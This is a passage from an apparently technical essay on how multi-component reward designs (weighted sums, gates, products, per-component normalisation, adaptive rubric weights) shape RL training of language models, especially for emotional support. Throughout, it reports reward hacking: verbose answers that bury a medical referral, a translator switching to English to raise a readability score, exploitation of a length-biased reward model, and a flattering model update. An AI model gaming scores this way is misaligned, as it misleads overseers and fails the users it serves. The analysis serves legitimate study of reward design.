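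They then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on the weighted sum. Coverage, the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Appropriateness, the score on physician-written criteria that training never used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral must not be buried in verbose text.

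To find the cause, the researchers changed one thing at a time:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with critical criteria weighted three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, with a strong KL penalty (β = 0.04) | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Sum, with one added criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
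| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers and better weights hardly helped. The KL penalty restored appropriateness mostly by keeping the model close to where it started. Grouping the criteria helped, even with their wording unchanged. A reply earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group, so the reward for meeting one depends on how likely the others are to hold. The policy therefore gains most by completing a group it already nearly meets. For example, in a group of four equally weighted, independent criteria, if the policy meets each of the first three half the time, progress on the fourth earns half as much as it would in a sum. If it meets each of them 90% of the time, the same progress earns almost three times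 as much as in a sum.

The paper's full method sorts the criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short description. Each description ends with a failure clause naming something that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. For the user who wants to resign, a similar clause could void a group if the reply encourages an irreversible step tonight. Reply A would then lose that group's reward however warm it was. To handle unmet prerequisites, *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) instead proposes recording the dependencies between criteria in a graph and adjusting their scores accordingly.

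The experiments are good evidence that adding up separate criteria caused much of the damage. They don't show that a strict "all or nothing" rule is needed to fix it, because giving partial credit for each group worked about as well (36.3), and so did having the judge read the whole checklist and give one score from 1 to 10. Keeping the plain sum but adding one criterion, that the reply should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, recovered nearly as much as grouping did. The comparison favors that criterion because it closely resembled what the physicians' criteria test, but the result still suggests that the rubric's omissions were part of the problem.

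Even the best of these rewards left the model's answers much less appropriate than before training. The group scores are still added together, so extra material still raises the reward, and the answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000.

On a common set of four general criteria, training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in creative and other writing. With the rewritten groups, the loss in dialogue shrank to 0.3 points. But two judges who compared the dialogue replies without a rubric preferred the model trained on the sum to the untrained one. None of these tests involved emotional support, but a support rubric with many easy items, such as naming the emotion or thanking the user for sharing, would probably lead to the same behaviour. A rubric with three broad scores offers fewer easy points, though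 a high score on one can still offset a low score on another.

### The costs of stricter rules

Gates give the policy less to learn from. In the running example, A and D both get zero, so the update treats them alike, although A is much closer to being a good reply. If no reply in a group passes, all the advantages are zero. If the policy passes a gate 10% of the time, this happens in about 43% of groups of eight. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged all the criteria into a single all-or-nothing score, every reply received the same reward in about two thirds of the sampled groups. Appropriateness didn't fall (36.9), but coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5.

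Rescaling the scores within each group, as Yu and colleagues do, can soften a gate. If every reply falls short on an essential criterion, the best of them can get half credit for it and may still pass the gate. This gives the policy a training signal but sometimes rewards a failed reply.

Products are sensitive to noisy scores. If a judge mistakenly gives C 0.2 for validation instead of 0.1, C's product doubles, while its equally weighted mean rises only from 0.60 to 0.63. If a judge mistakenly gives B zero for helpfulness, B's product drops to zero and B ranks below stock sympathy, although its mean would still be 0.47. A gate is similarly sensitive near its threshold, where a small error can remove the whole reward.

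A criterion with very noisy scores is a poor choice for a gate or a product, so it helps to find out which scores are noisy. *RAR^2* (2026) does this by separating the variation in a criterion's scores into stable differences between replies and noise in the judgement of a single reply.

Setting a floor is a value judgement, just as setting a weight is. With the relevance floor kept at 0.5, A wins if the helpfulness floor is 0.3 or lower, B wins if it is above 0.3 and up to 0.8, and C wins if it is above 0.8 and up to 0.9. The designer can't determine by measurement which of these is right. A helpfulness floor could also reject the replies that users want when they aren't looking for advice. However, floors are easier to discuss than weights. A clinician may have no opinion on whether validation should have a weight of 0.5 or 0.6, but could well have one on which failures are unacceptable.

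### Results that no weighted sum selects

The frontier is the set of results where no quality can rise without another falling. A weighted sum can miss some points on the frontier, whatever weights the designer chooses.

Suppose the policy can't write anything as good as B. Its options are A, C and a new reply E, which is a decent compromise. All three score 0.8 for relevance.

| Reply | Validation | Helpfulness |
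|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 |

E is on the frontier, because neither A nor C matches it on both qualities. In a weighted sum, E beats A only if the ratio of the validation weight to the helpfulness weight is below 0.7, and beats C only if that ratio is above 0.8. No weights satisfy both conditions, so E never comes first.

On a graph, E lies slightly below the straight line from A to C, in a dent in the frontier. Points with the same weighted sum also form a straight line. Changing the weights tilts this line, but as it moves outwards, the last point it touches is always A or C. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) describes this as a fundamental limitation of weighted sums.

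Lines of equal product are curved, so they can reach E. E's product is 0.232, compared with 0.216 for A and 0.072 for C. The gate from the first table also selects E, because A fails on helpfulness and E validates more than C. Such rules can be hard to train with. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that a method based on the logarithm of a product could in theory reach such points, but reports that nonlinear rules failed in its experiments. One version made the training signal too variable for the algorithm to control.

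How much this matters depends on whether the designer cares about averages or individual replies. A policy that writes A half the time and C half the time averages 0.5 for validation and 0.6 for helpfulness, which is slightly better than E. But half of its users would be encouraged to resign tonight, and the other half would get advice with hardly any comfort. For emotional support, it seems better to give each user a balanced reply.

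### Three rewards for emotional support

Published systems for emotional support mix these rules. The simplest is Empathy-R1, which Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built to answer long posts from people seeking mental health support in Chinese. The model first analyses the person's emotions, the causes and beliefs behind them, what the person wants, and how to respond. Then it writes the answer. Its reward is

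R = format + answer

where each term is 0 or 1. The format term checks that all the parts are present. For the answer term, a reward model converts the post and the answer into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the answer gets 1 if the two are similar enough. The reward model learned from counsellors' replies, which it had to tell apart from generic replies, replies with mismatched emotions and replies to other posts.

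A well-formatted bad answer gets the same reward as a badly formatted good one. This probably matters only early in training, because the model had already practised the format on 200 examples, and once all four replies in a group have the right format, that term cancels out of the advantage. After that, only the similarity threshold can separate the replies. A reply that has passed the threshold gets no extra reward for improving further, and if all four pass, the model learns nothing from the group.

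Twenty annotators ranked six models' answers to 100 posts. They put Empathy-R1 first 44.3% of the time and its untrained base model first 16.3% of the time. Yao and colleagues didn't test the two reward terms separately, so the result supports the system as a whole but provides little evidence about the effect of adding the terms together.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Echo-N1, a companion model with 32 billion parameters, on the unweighted sum of an empathy reward and a human-likeness reward, each 0 or 1. A reply earns the empathy reward if a trained judge rates it better than a reference reply of middling quality, and the human-likeness reward if another judge classifies it as written by a person. Under this formula, a reply can make up for a lack of empathy by sounding human. But the paper describes the training data as a union of conversations rewarded for empathy and small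 talk rewarded for human-likeness. If each conversation used only one of the rewards, a reply could not make up for missing one by earning the other.

Echo-N1 also uses multiplication, but in training the empathy judge. The judge reasons about which of two replies is better and then gives a verdict. Its reward is

R = quality of the reasoning × correctness of the verdict

where the reasoning scores between 0 and 1 and the verdict scores 0 or 1. Good reasoning can't make up for a wrong verdict, and a correct guess with poor reasoning earns little. When Zhang, Sun and colleagues removed the reasoning term, the judge's reward quickly reached its ceiling and its accuracy on held-out examples then declined. With the term included, accuracy kept improving. This is good evidence for scoring the reasoning. It doesn't show that multiplying works better than adding, because they didn't try adding the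 two terms.

Their other experiments offer some support for rewards that are either 0 or 1, despite the loss of detail. With a different reward model, which tended to give higher scores to long replies, the policy began to exploit this bias later when trained on such rewards than when trained on continuous scores.

Keerthana and Gupta propose a weighted sum combined with a constraint. The sum has weights w1 for engagement and w2 for emotional fit, and subtracts w3 when a reply breaks a safety rule. If w3 is too small, an unsafe reply can still outscore a safe one. Suppose w1 and w2 are both 1 and w3 is 0.5. An unsafe reply that scores 0.9 for both engagement and emotional fit gets 1.3, while a safe reply that scores 0.6 for both gets 1.2. If the scores run from 0 to 1, w3 must be larger than w1 + w2 to ensure that every safe reply outscores every unsafe one.

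The constraint caps the expected total cost of emotional and ethical violations over a whole conversation. As in Safe RLHF, a multiplier rises while the cost exceeds the cap. A safety violation can therefore count twice, once through the fixed penalty and once through the multiplier, which makes it harder to tell how heavily the reward weighs safety. Keerthana and Gupta let the cap vary with the domain and use, and suggest it could represent how much user distress or how many clinically unsafe actions a designer will tolerate. With any cap above zero, the designer accepts some distress or unsafe actions in exchange for more engagement or a better emotional fit.

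## The weight on paper and the weight in training

Even in a plain weighted sum, the weights don't show how much each component of the reward will influence the policy. The policy learns only from differences within a group of replies, so a component affects training only to the extent that those replies score differently on it.

People who design school ratings have the same problem. Shear and Nath (2024), in *Nominal and effective weights of composite accountability ratings*, call the coefficients in a weighted composite its nominal weights, because they represent what the designers intend. The effective weights are each indicator's actual contributions. US states struggle to decide whether achievement and growth should count equally, but according to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding Nominal and Effective Weights in School Accountability Systems* (2019), the weights they choose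 often don't reflect each indicator's influence on the final score.

### Measuring effective weight

One way to measure a component's effective weight is to calculate its share of the variation in total reward within a group of replies:

share_k = w_k × cov(r_k, R) / var(R)

The nominal weight of component k is w_k, its scores are r_k, and the total rewards are R. The variance, var(R), measures how widely the total rewards spread around their average. The covariance, cov(r_k, R), is positive if replies that score well on the component also tend to get high total rewards, and negative if they tend to get low ones. Since R is the weighted sum of the components, the terms w_k cov(r_k, R) add up to var(R), so the shares add up to 1.

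This is a standard decomposition of variance, and it serves here only as a diagnostic. GRPO never calculates it. For the replies to the user who wants to resign, it gives these shares:

| Replies compared | Nominal weights (relevance, validation, helpfulness) | Relevance | Validation | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 54% | −3% | 49% |
| A, B, C, D | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 50% | 14% | 36% |
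| A, B, C, D | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 14% | 95% | −9% |
| A, B, C | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0% | 125% | −25% |

With equal weights, validation has a third of the nominal weight but almost no influence. Its covariance with the reward is −0.002 and the reward's variance is 0.023, so it contributes about −3% of that variance (1/3 × −0.002 / 0.023). The replies that validate well tend to do badly on something else. A is unhelpful, D is unhelpful and irrelevant, and C, which hardly validates, is the most helpful of the four.

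With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, by contrast, helpfulness still earns reward, but its share is −9%, so the update tends to favour less helpful replies. If the update changes each reply's probability in proportion to its advantage, making A 18% more likely and C 18% less likely, the policy's average validation score rises by about 0.03 and its average helpfulness falls by about 0.01.

If relevance and helpfulness have equal weights, all three shares are positive only when the validation weight is about 1.1 to 2.4 times each of the other two. The weights 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 are in that range.

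The shares also depend on which replies the policy happens to draft. Without D, the other three all score 0.8 for relevance, so relevance contributes nothing at any weight. Helpfulness drops from 49% to −25% although no weight has changed. D was the reply that made helpfulness look valuable, because it was the least helpful and had by far the lowest reward. Among A, B and C, the most helpful reply (C) has the lowest reward. (A share can exceed 100% when another is negative.)

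Adding a component also changes the shares of all the others. OpenAI gave this as part of its explanation for the flattering GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025.

The exact percentages need some caution. *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish* (Carlson, 2014) shows that a component's unique contribution to a composite's variance is unambiguously defined only if the components are uncorrelated. Relevance and helpfulness are strongly correlated in the example, mostly because D scores badly on both, so another formula could reasonably divide the credit between them differently. The sign of a share is more informative because it indicates whether the update tends to raise or lower the average score on that component.

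A designer cannot always get the intended shares by choosing better weights. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, 2013) used a different measure of importance to examine five composite indicators, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. In many cases, a component's declared importance was very different from its actual effect, and correlations in the data often meant that no set of non-negative weights could produce the declared importance.

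### When the widest spread wins

A component can also dominate because its scores are more spread out. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived a formula for this that is closely related to the share. For a large group of replies, the correlation between a component's scores and the advantage under GRPO is

corr(r_k, A) = (σ_k² + X_k) / (σ_k × σ)

where σ_k is the standard deviation of the component's scores (after any weighting), X_k is the sum of its covariances with the other components, and σ is the standard deviation of the total reward. The numerator is the component's covariance with the total, as in the share. A component therefore has more influence when its own scores vary widely, and less when it conflicts with the others.

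They tested this on translation into easily readable Japanese, with one score for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more. When they trained a small Llama model with GRPO on the sum of the two scores, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by writing in English. A judge not involved in training preferred its output to the original model's only 36% of the time.

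MO-GRPO divides each component's scores by their standard deviation within the group before adding them. With this change, readability reached 0.69, accuracy reached 0.66, and the judge preferred the trained model 69% of the time.

However, the readability score was also faulty, because text in the wrong language scored highly. In a similar experiment with Chinese, GRPO raised the share of outputs in another language from 15% to 69%. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for such outputs, the share fell to 1%, and the judge preferred the GRPO model to the original 72% of the time. Fixing the score therefore worked nearly as well as rebalancing it with MO-GRPO, whose model the judge preferred to the original 74% of the time.

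A score can also vary widely just because it is noisy. In a simpler test, Ichihara and colleagues had GRPO choose among 50 actions using three scores, whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned the two less noisy scores slowly or not at all. An erratic validation judge could similarly outweigh a consistent helpfulness judge, and the share formula would count the noise as influence.

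### Normalising before adding

A similar method became better known in January 2026 as Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, or GDPO. It came from a different team than the one that built ESCRAG-R1. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a problem with the original GRPO, which adds up the components and then divides by the standard deviation of the totals.

Suppose the policy writes two replies per group, and two components each score a reply 0 or 1. The replies' totals are 0 and 1 in one group, and 0 and 2 in another. GRPO gives the replies advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both groups, because the gap between the totals is twice as large in the second group but so is the standard deviation it is divided by. The reply that scores 2 arguably deserves a larger advantage than the one that scores 1, since it satisfies both components.

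GDPO calculates the advantage in a different order:

1. For each component separately, it subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation.
2. It multiplies these normalised scores by the nominal weights and adds them up for each reply.
3. It subtracts the average of these sums over the whole training batch and divides by their standard deviation, which stops the advantages from growing as designers add components.

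In the group with totals of 0 and 1, the replies differ on only one component, so the sums after the second step are −0.71 and +0.71. In the group with totals of 0 and 2, they differ on both, so the sums are −1.41 and +1.41. The third step keeps this difference because it treats the whole batch alike. Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed without this step.

The paper's argument goes wrong in another example. One component scores three replies 1, 1 and 0, and the other scores them 0, 0 and 1, so each reply gets a total of 1. The paper says that GDPO would give these replies non-zero advantages. With equal weights, the advantages would all be zero, because the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites and cancel when added.

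The experiments compare the two methods on tasks where a program can check the answer. All figures in this table are percentages.

| Task and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software tools, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| | Correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| | Answers over the length limit | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
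| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| | Answers over the length limit | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| CodeContests programming, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Tests passed | 47.3 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| | Answers over the length limit | 83.0 | 19.3 | 15.8 |
| | Programs with bugs | 29.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

GDPO did at least as well as GRPO on every measure here, though GRPO was slightly more accurate on a few easier mathematics benchmarks. Training with either method lowered the models' accuracy on AIME, a difficult competition exam, because the models also had to keep their answers under 4,000 tokens, but the drop was smaller with GDPO.

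Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, the form that Baldo and colleagues used for counselling. On the tool-calling task, the model trained this way chose the right tools about as well but got the required format right 0% of the time. Effective weight can't explain this, because dividing the total by a single number leaves every component's share the same. Liu and colleagues attribute it to unstable training.

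Other developers soon took up the method. *AesCode* (2026) trains a model to write code for attractive web pages, using seven scores that differ in scale and difficulty, and normalises each score only over the outputs to which it applies. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives another reason to normalise separately. When components conflict, their differences partly cancel, so the total hardly varies, and dividing by its small standard deviation can turn noise into large advantages. With equal weights, this happens among A, B and C, whose rewards differ by at most 0.13, but after the division B's advantage is +1.2 and C's is −1.2.

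### What normalising leaves unsolved

In the running example, GDPO hardly helps validation. With equal weights, it changes the shares from −3% to about 0 for validation, from 54% to 60% for relevance, and from 49% to 40% for helpfulness. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the share for helpfulness goes from −9% to −8%. All three scores already had similar spreads, so normalisation had little to correct. The conflict comes from the replies themselves, because the policy generated none that were both very comforting and very useful.

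Ichihara and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a general assistant on two conflicting scores, one from a reward model that tends to prefer long answers and one for staying close to a reference length. GRPO raised the first score but lowered the second, while MO-GRPO barely changed either. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when both scores matter, but it also means the model learned very little.

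Separate normalisation also changes the rate at which one quality can make up for another. In the weighted sum, A and B tie when validation has a weight of 0.5, helpfulness 0.3 and relevance 0.2. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), who used GDPO to train image-captioning models in *BalCapRL*, prove that methods which add the scores before normalising them can't distinguish replies with equal totals, and regard this as a loss of information. But a designer who chose those weights carefully may have meant A and B to be equally good. GDPO puts A ahead because the validation scores in this group are slightly less spread out than the helpfulness scores, and dividing by a smaller spread makes them count for more. The switching ratio between A and B falls from 1.67 to 1.47, and would change again with other replies in the group.

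Very small differences cause a more serious problem. If three replies score 0.80 for relevance and the fourth scores 0.79, the fourth gets a normalised score of −1.73, the same as it would get if its relevance score were 0.20, as D's is. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this prevents the problem only if the constant is about as large as the differences. Liu and colleagues' scores came from programs, which don't vary by 0.01 between similar answers, but the scores of a language model judging validation easily could.

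Dividing by a fixed standard deviation, measured once before training, avoids this. When Ichihara and colleagues tried it on translation, it prevented the collapse into English and did almost as well as MO-GRPO, but they warn that the right value differs between kinds of text. For emotional support, a fixed value still seems safer if the judges are noisy, as long as the designer measures it on conversations like those in training.

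### When a component saturates

A component saturates when nearly all replies get the same score for it, usually the highest. Its effective weight then drops to about zero, however large its nominal weight. This is harmless if the policy has really learned the quality and retains it. But a saturated score no longer rewards improvement, and all the remaining reward signal comes from the other components.

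Easy components saturate first, and optimizing them can hurt performance on harder ones. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs, the models reached nearly full marks for length within about 100 steps, while their accuracy fell. To counter this, the researchers kept the weight on accuracy at 1 and tried weights of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on length. On AIME, the first two reductions changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only at 0.25.

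This is likely because the shorter of two equally accurate answers gets a higher reward at any positive weight. The weight matters only when the policy has to choose between a short answer and a correct one. Similarly, a low weight on naming the user's emotion would probably do little to stop a support model from naming it in every reply, since doing so is easy and rarely lowers the scores on the other components.

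Making the easy score depend on the hard one worked better. Liu and colleagues gave the length point only to correct answers. With GDPO, the 7B model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above its level before training, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With this condition in place, changing the weight on length had a steadier effect.

A designer could do the same with the four replies by counting validation only if helpfulness is at least 0.5. A and D then lose their validation scores. With equal weights, A's advantage drops from +0.08 to −0.08, and the shares become 30% for relevance, 27% for validation and 43% for helpfulness. Validation now has real influence, which GDPO could not give it, but the 27% counts only validation that comes with useful help. The original validation scores have a clearly negative covariance with the new reward, so the policy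 would become less comforting on average, at least until it learned to write more replies like B.

Normalising each component separately makes the penalty for breaking a rule larger when fewer replies in the group break it. If half of 16 replies break a rule, each of them gets a normalised score of about −1 for it, but if only one does, that reply gets nearly −4. This might be why the longest answers kept getting shorter under GDPO even though almost all answers were already within the length limit, while under GRPO they began to grow again after about 400 steps. A heavy penalty for rare failures is desirable for a rule against encouraging self-harm, provided that the failure isn't the judge's mistake.

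### Letting training adjust the weights

Because fixed weights can have such unpredictable effects, some researchers adjust them during training. Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues (2024) did this in *Dynamic Reward Adjustment in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Counselor Reflection Generation* for a model that writes reflections, short statements in which a counsellor mirrors a client's thoughts and feelings. They scored each one on reflection quality, fluency and coherence with what the client had said.

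Their method, DynaOpt, starts with equal weights and adjusts them with a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial and error which of several options works best. At regular intervals, the bandit either increases one of the three weights or leaves them all unchanged. The model trains with the resulting weights, then writes reflections for a separate set of conversations. If its average scores have improved, the bandit becomes more likely to repeat that choice. A variant called C-DynaOpt also takes the current weights and scores into account.

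Training with equal weights improved the reflection score by 4.5% over a model that had only imitated human reflections, while C-DynaOpt improved it by 6.1% and DynaOpt by 7.8%. Two methods that trained on one score at a time lowered it. DynaOpt gained slightly less than equal weighting on fluency (7.0% against 8.1%) and coherence (5.0% against 5.4%), so part of its advantage came from shifting training towards reflection.

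Two experts in motivational interviewing, the counselling style the model was trained to use, rated 100 reflections from each system. They scored reflection quality at 28.3 out of 100 with equal weights, 29.9 with C-DynaOpt and 32.1 with DynaOpt. A simple reflection, which only rephrases what the client said, would score 50, so even the best model often failed to reflect at all. The model was small even for 2024, and the human ratings came from a single training run of each system.

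DynaOpt also has the problem of scale, because it rewards its bandit with the sum of the changes in the three raw scores. A score that moves in larger steps therefore has more influence over the weights. Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization*, agree that the relationship between fixed weights and performance isn't linear, but object that dynamic weighting requires more computation without guaranteeing better results.

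At each training step, DynaOpt also uses the same reward weights for every client, whether the client is in tears or asking for a phone number.

### Weights that change with the conversation

Huang and colleagues address this with Context-Adaptive Rubric Evolution (CARE, September 2026), the system mentioned earlier that writes a new rubric at every turn. A model called the rubric generator reads the conversation so far, chooses the weights for cognitive, affective and proactive empathy, and writes the criteria for each.

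In the paper's examples, the generator set the weights at 0.40 for cognitive empathy, 0.35 for affective and 0.25 for proactive for a user in a complicated conflict over a possible break-up. For a parent who took a son's withdrawal as a personal failure, it weighted affective empathy highest, at 0.45. For someone with a leaking pipe and a brother who wouldn't respond, it set proactive empathy at 0.45 and affective at only 0.25.

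These modest changes can reverse a ranking. Suppose relevance, validation and helpfulness roughly stand in for cognitive, affective and proactive empathy. With the weights for the self-blaming parent (0.30, 0.45 and 0.25), A scores 0.72 and B 0.71. With the weights for the leaking pipe (0.30, 0.25 and 0.45), A scores 0.60 and B 0.75. Validation's effective share falls from 36% to −14%.

The user who wants to resign feels worthless, so they are more like the parent than the person with the leak. Sensible weights for that emotional state could therefore rank the reply that supports resigning tonight first by a narrow margin. A good rubric would have to prevent this through its criteria, for instance by including one that scores whether the reply leaves the user room to reconsider.

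### How the rubric generator learns

The generator, based on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, learns in two stages. In the first, it imitates about 1,500 rubrics that another language model wrote for existing support conversations. That model's input included the supporter's real reply and labels for the strategies in it, such as questioning, reassurance or advice. Huang and colleagues had assigned each strategy to one type of empathy. They kept a rubric only if two other models approved its quality and gave the real reply similar scores under it.

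In the second stage, the generator learns from 2,800 pairs of replies. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which reply was better. The generator sees only the conversation and writes a rubric for it, and a judge uses this rubric to score both replies. The generator's own reward is composite:

reward = preference + 0.1 × alignment + 0.3 × format

The preference term is high if the rubric gives the better reply higher scores. For each criterion, it passes the difference between the two replies' scores through a function that levels off, so one huge difference can't outweigh all the others. It then combines the results using the rubric's weights.

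The alignment term compares the weights with the strategies in the preferred reply. The type of empathy with the most strategies should have the highest weight, and a type with none should not outweigh a type that has some. The term starts at 1 and drops by 0.5 for each violation. It therefore rewards the generator for ranking the three types correctly, but not for how far apart it sets their weights. The format term is 1 if the rubric has the required structure and 0 if not.

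After these two stages the generator stays fixed, and the dialogue policy trains on its rubrics, writing six replies at each turn.

### How much the changing weights contribute

Huang and colleagues removed parts of CARE and trained the policy again. They report the results on SentientBench, the benchmark of supportive conversations, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge:

| Reward used to train the policy | Score | Conversations that succeeded |
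|---|---|---|
| Single score from an existing reward model | 22.92 | 1% |
| Rubrics from the generator after its first stage only | 28.21 | 11% |
| Changing weights, six fixed criteria | 41.62 | 1% |
| Changing criteria, equal weights | 64.20 | 34% |
| Full CARE | 91.41 | 72% |

Setting all the weights to one third lowered CARE's score by 27 points, and replacing its changing criteria with a fixed list lowered it by 50. The weights and criteria both seem to matter, but the criteria matter more. This helps to explain CARE's lead over the emotion reward of Wang and colleagues, which scored 46.5 with the same judge. CARE still beat that reward when only the weights were made equal, but not when only the criteria were fixed.

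Even so, the 27-point loss doesn't show that weights need to change from turn to turn. Equal weights differ from CARE's in being both constant and equal. A constant set of unequal weights, such as CARE's own averages, might have recovered much of the loss, but Huang and colleagues didn't test one. The generator had also learned to write criteria that worked with its own weights, so removing them after training probably did more harm than training it with equal weights from the start would have.

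After the first stage, the generator gave cognitive empathy the most weight at almost every turn and for almost every emotion. After learning from human preferences, it gave affective empathy the most weight early in the conversation, then gradually lowered that weight until cognitive empathy overtook it around turn 8. It also gave affective empathy more weight when the user's emotion was negative.

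This fits the idea that people need comfort before analysis. The rest of the sequence Huang and colleagues propose, in which practical guidance comes last, has less support because the average weight on proactive empathy stayed low. The policy's training conversations lasted only eight turns. If the same pattern held there, affective empathy had the highest average weight for nearly all of the training, and the policy was trained little on the later priorities.

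The generator is also far from reliable. Huang and colleagues tested it on 166 pairs of replies held out from training. Its rubrics favoured the reply that people preferred in 59.4% of pairs, tied in 11.5% and favoured the other reply in 29.1%. The first figure was 49.3% before any training, so both stages together added about ten points, or 17 pairs. Removing the alignment term lowered the result to 56.4%, a difference of only five pairs, which could easily be chance.

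A policy can still learn from a signal that is often wrong, because errors in different directions tend to average out over many groups. In a blind comparison of replies to 50 conversations, 15 annotators with a background in psychology chose CARE's reply 51.5% of the time and those of two rival systems about 24% each, excluding ties. But averaging doesn't remove consistent errors. If the generator regularly gives comfort too much weight for users who are about to make a rash decision, more training will only teach the policy to comfort them more.

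## Trading empathy against safety, accuracy and the purpose of the conversation

Training a policy to comfort people more does no harm if its replies stay as safe, accurate and useful as before. In three studies published in 2026, however, some other quality got worse or improved less than it could have. These studies are the main evidence for a trade-off between empathy and other qualities, though much of that trade-off may have been avoidable.

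### When a loss is a trade-off

Suppose training moves the policy from replies like B, which scores 0.6 for validation and 0.8 for helpfulness, to replies that score 0.8 and 0.5. Validation has risen by 0.2 and helpfulness has fallen by 0.3. But perhaps the policy could have learned to write replies that score 0.8 for validation and 0.7 for helpfulness. In that case, helpfulness only had to fall by 0.1 to gain the extra validation, and better training would have avoided the other 0.2.

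Strictly speaking, a trade-off is a move along the frontier, where improving one quality makes another worse, so the designer has to decide which matters more. An avoidable loss leaves the policy inside the frontier, and the designer should look for better data, better scores or a different training method.

Finding one better policy proves that a loss was avoidable. Proving it was unavoidable is much harder, because failing to find a better policy doesn't show that none exists. The best achievable trade-off also depends on the model, since a larger one may write replies that a smaller one can't.

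### Empathy and safety in replies to patients

*Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 335 people who had experienced a mental health disorder in the previous two years. Empathy was the top priority for 62.7%. But the average ratings for empathy, active listening, trust, support for self-motivated change and respect for autonomy all fell between 4.16 and 4.35 out of 5, so respondents cared nearly as much about the other qualities. The researchers added safety as a sixth criterion because clinical practice requires it.

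The researchers turned 150 of the survey responses into personas, which are descriptions of patients for GPT-5 to act out. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote five replies to each of 2,379 posts from mental health forums. For each post, 50 personas ranked the replies on each criterion, and the best and worst replies became a training pair. They also used these pairs to train a separate reward model for each criterion.

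The dialogue model learned through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no groups of sampled replies. DPO takes two replies to the same message and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The multi-objective version, MODPO, uses pairs ranked on one quality and lets a reward model for another quality adjust how strongly each pair counts. With pairs ranked for empathy, a reward model for safety and equal weights, the loss for one pair is

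−log σ(2βΔ − m)

where Δ is how far training has shifted the policy towards the preferred reply (measured in log-probabilities, relative to the starting model). The margin m is the preferred reply's safety score minus the rejected reply's. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the policy stays to the starting model.

When training begins, Δ is zero and the strength of the update is proportional to σ(m). Suppose the personas prefer reply A to reply B for empathy. σ(m) is 0.73 if the safety model scores A one point higher than B, and 0.27 if it scores A one point lower. In the second case the policy would still learn to write more like A, but only a little over a third as strongly as in the first.

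In theory, MODPO leads to the same policy as training on a weighted sum of empathy and safety with a KL penalty, so it is another way to optimise a composite reward. For any single pair of replies, though, the safety score can weaken the push towards the more empathetic one but not reverse it. In GRPO with a weighted sum, a low safety score can make an empathetic reply's advantage negative, so that training makes the reply less likely.

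Beikzadeh and colleagues compared seven models on 600 new posts. For each pair of models, 50 personas not used in training judged which reply was better, and the majority vote decided the winner. The figures below are each model's average win rate against the other six.

| Training | Empathy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on empathy alone | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| MODPO on empathy and safety | 77.6% | 62.6% |
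| One loss that treats both sets of pairs alike | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Merging an empathy model with a safety model | 52.5% | 58.4% |
| Imitating the most empathetic replies | 20.9% | 44.8% |

The other two were GPT-4o and the untrained Mistral model. A safety figure of 47.8% means that the model won slightly under half of its safety comparisons, not that fewer than half of its replies were safe. The figure would change with different opponents.

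MODPO scored 14.8 percentage points higher on safety than the model trained on empathy alone, but 16.0 points lower on empathy. This is a plausible trade-off, because no other method clearly beat either model on both qualities. The merged model's losses were avoidable, because MODPO did better on both. The single joint loss matched MODPO on safety but scored 6.8 points lower on empathy, a gap that also looks avoidable.

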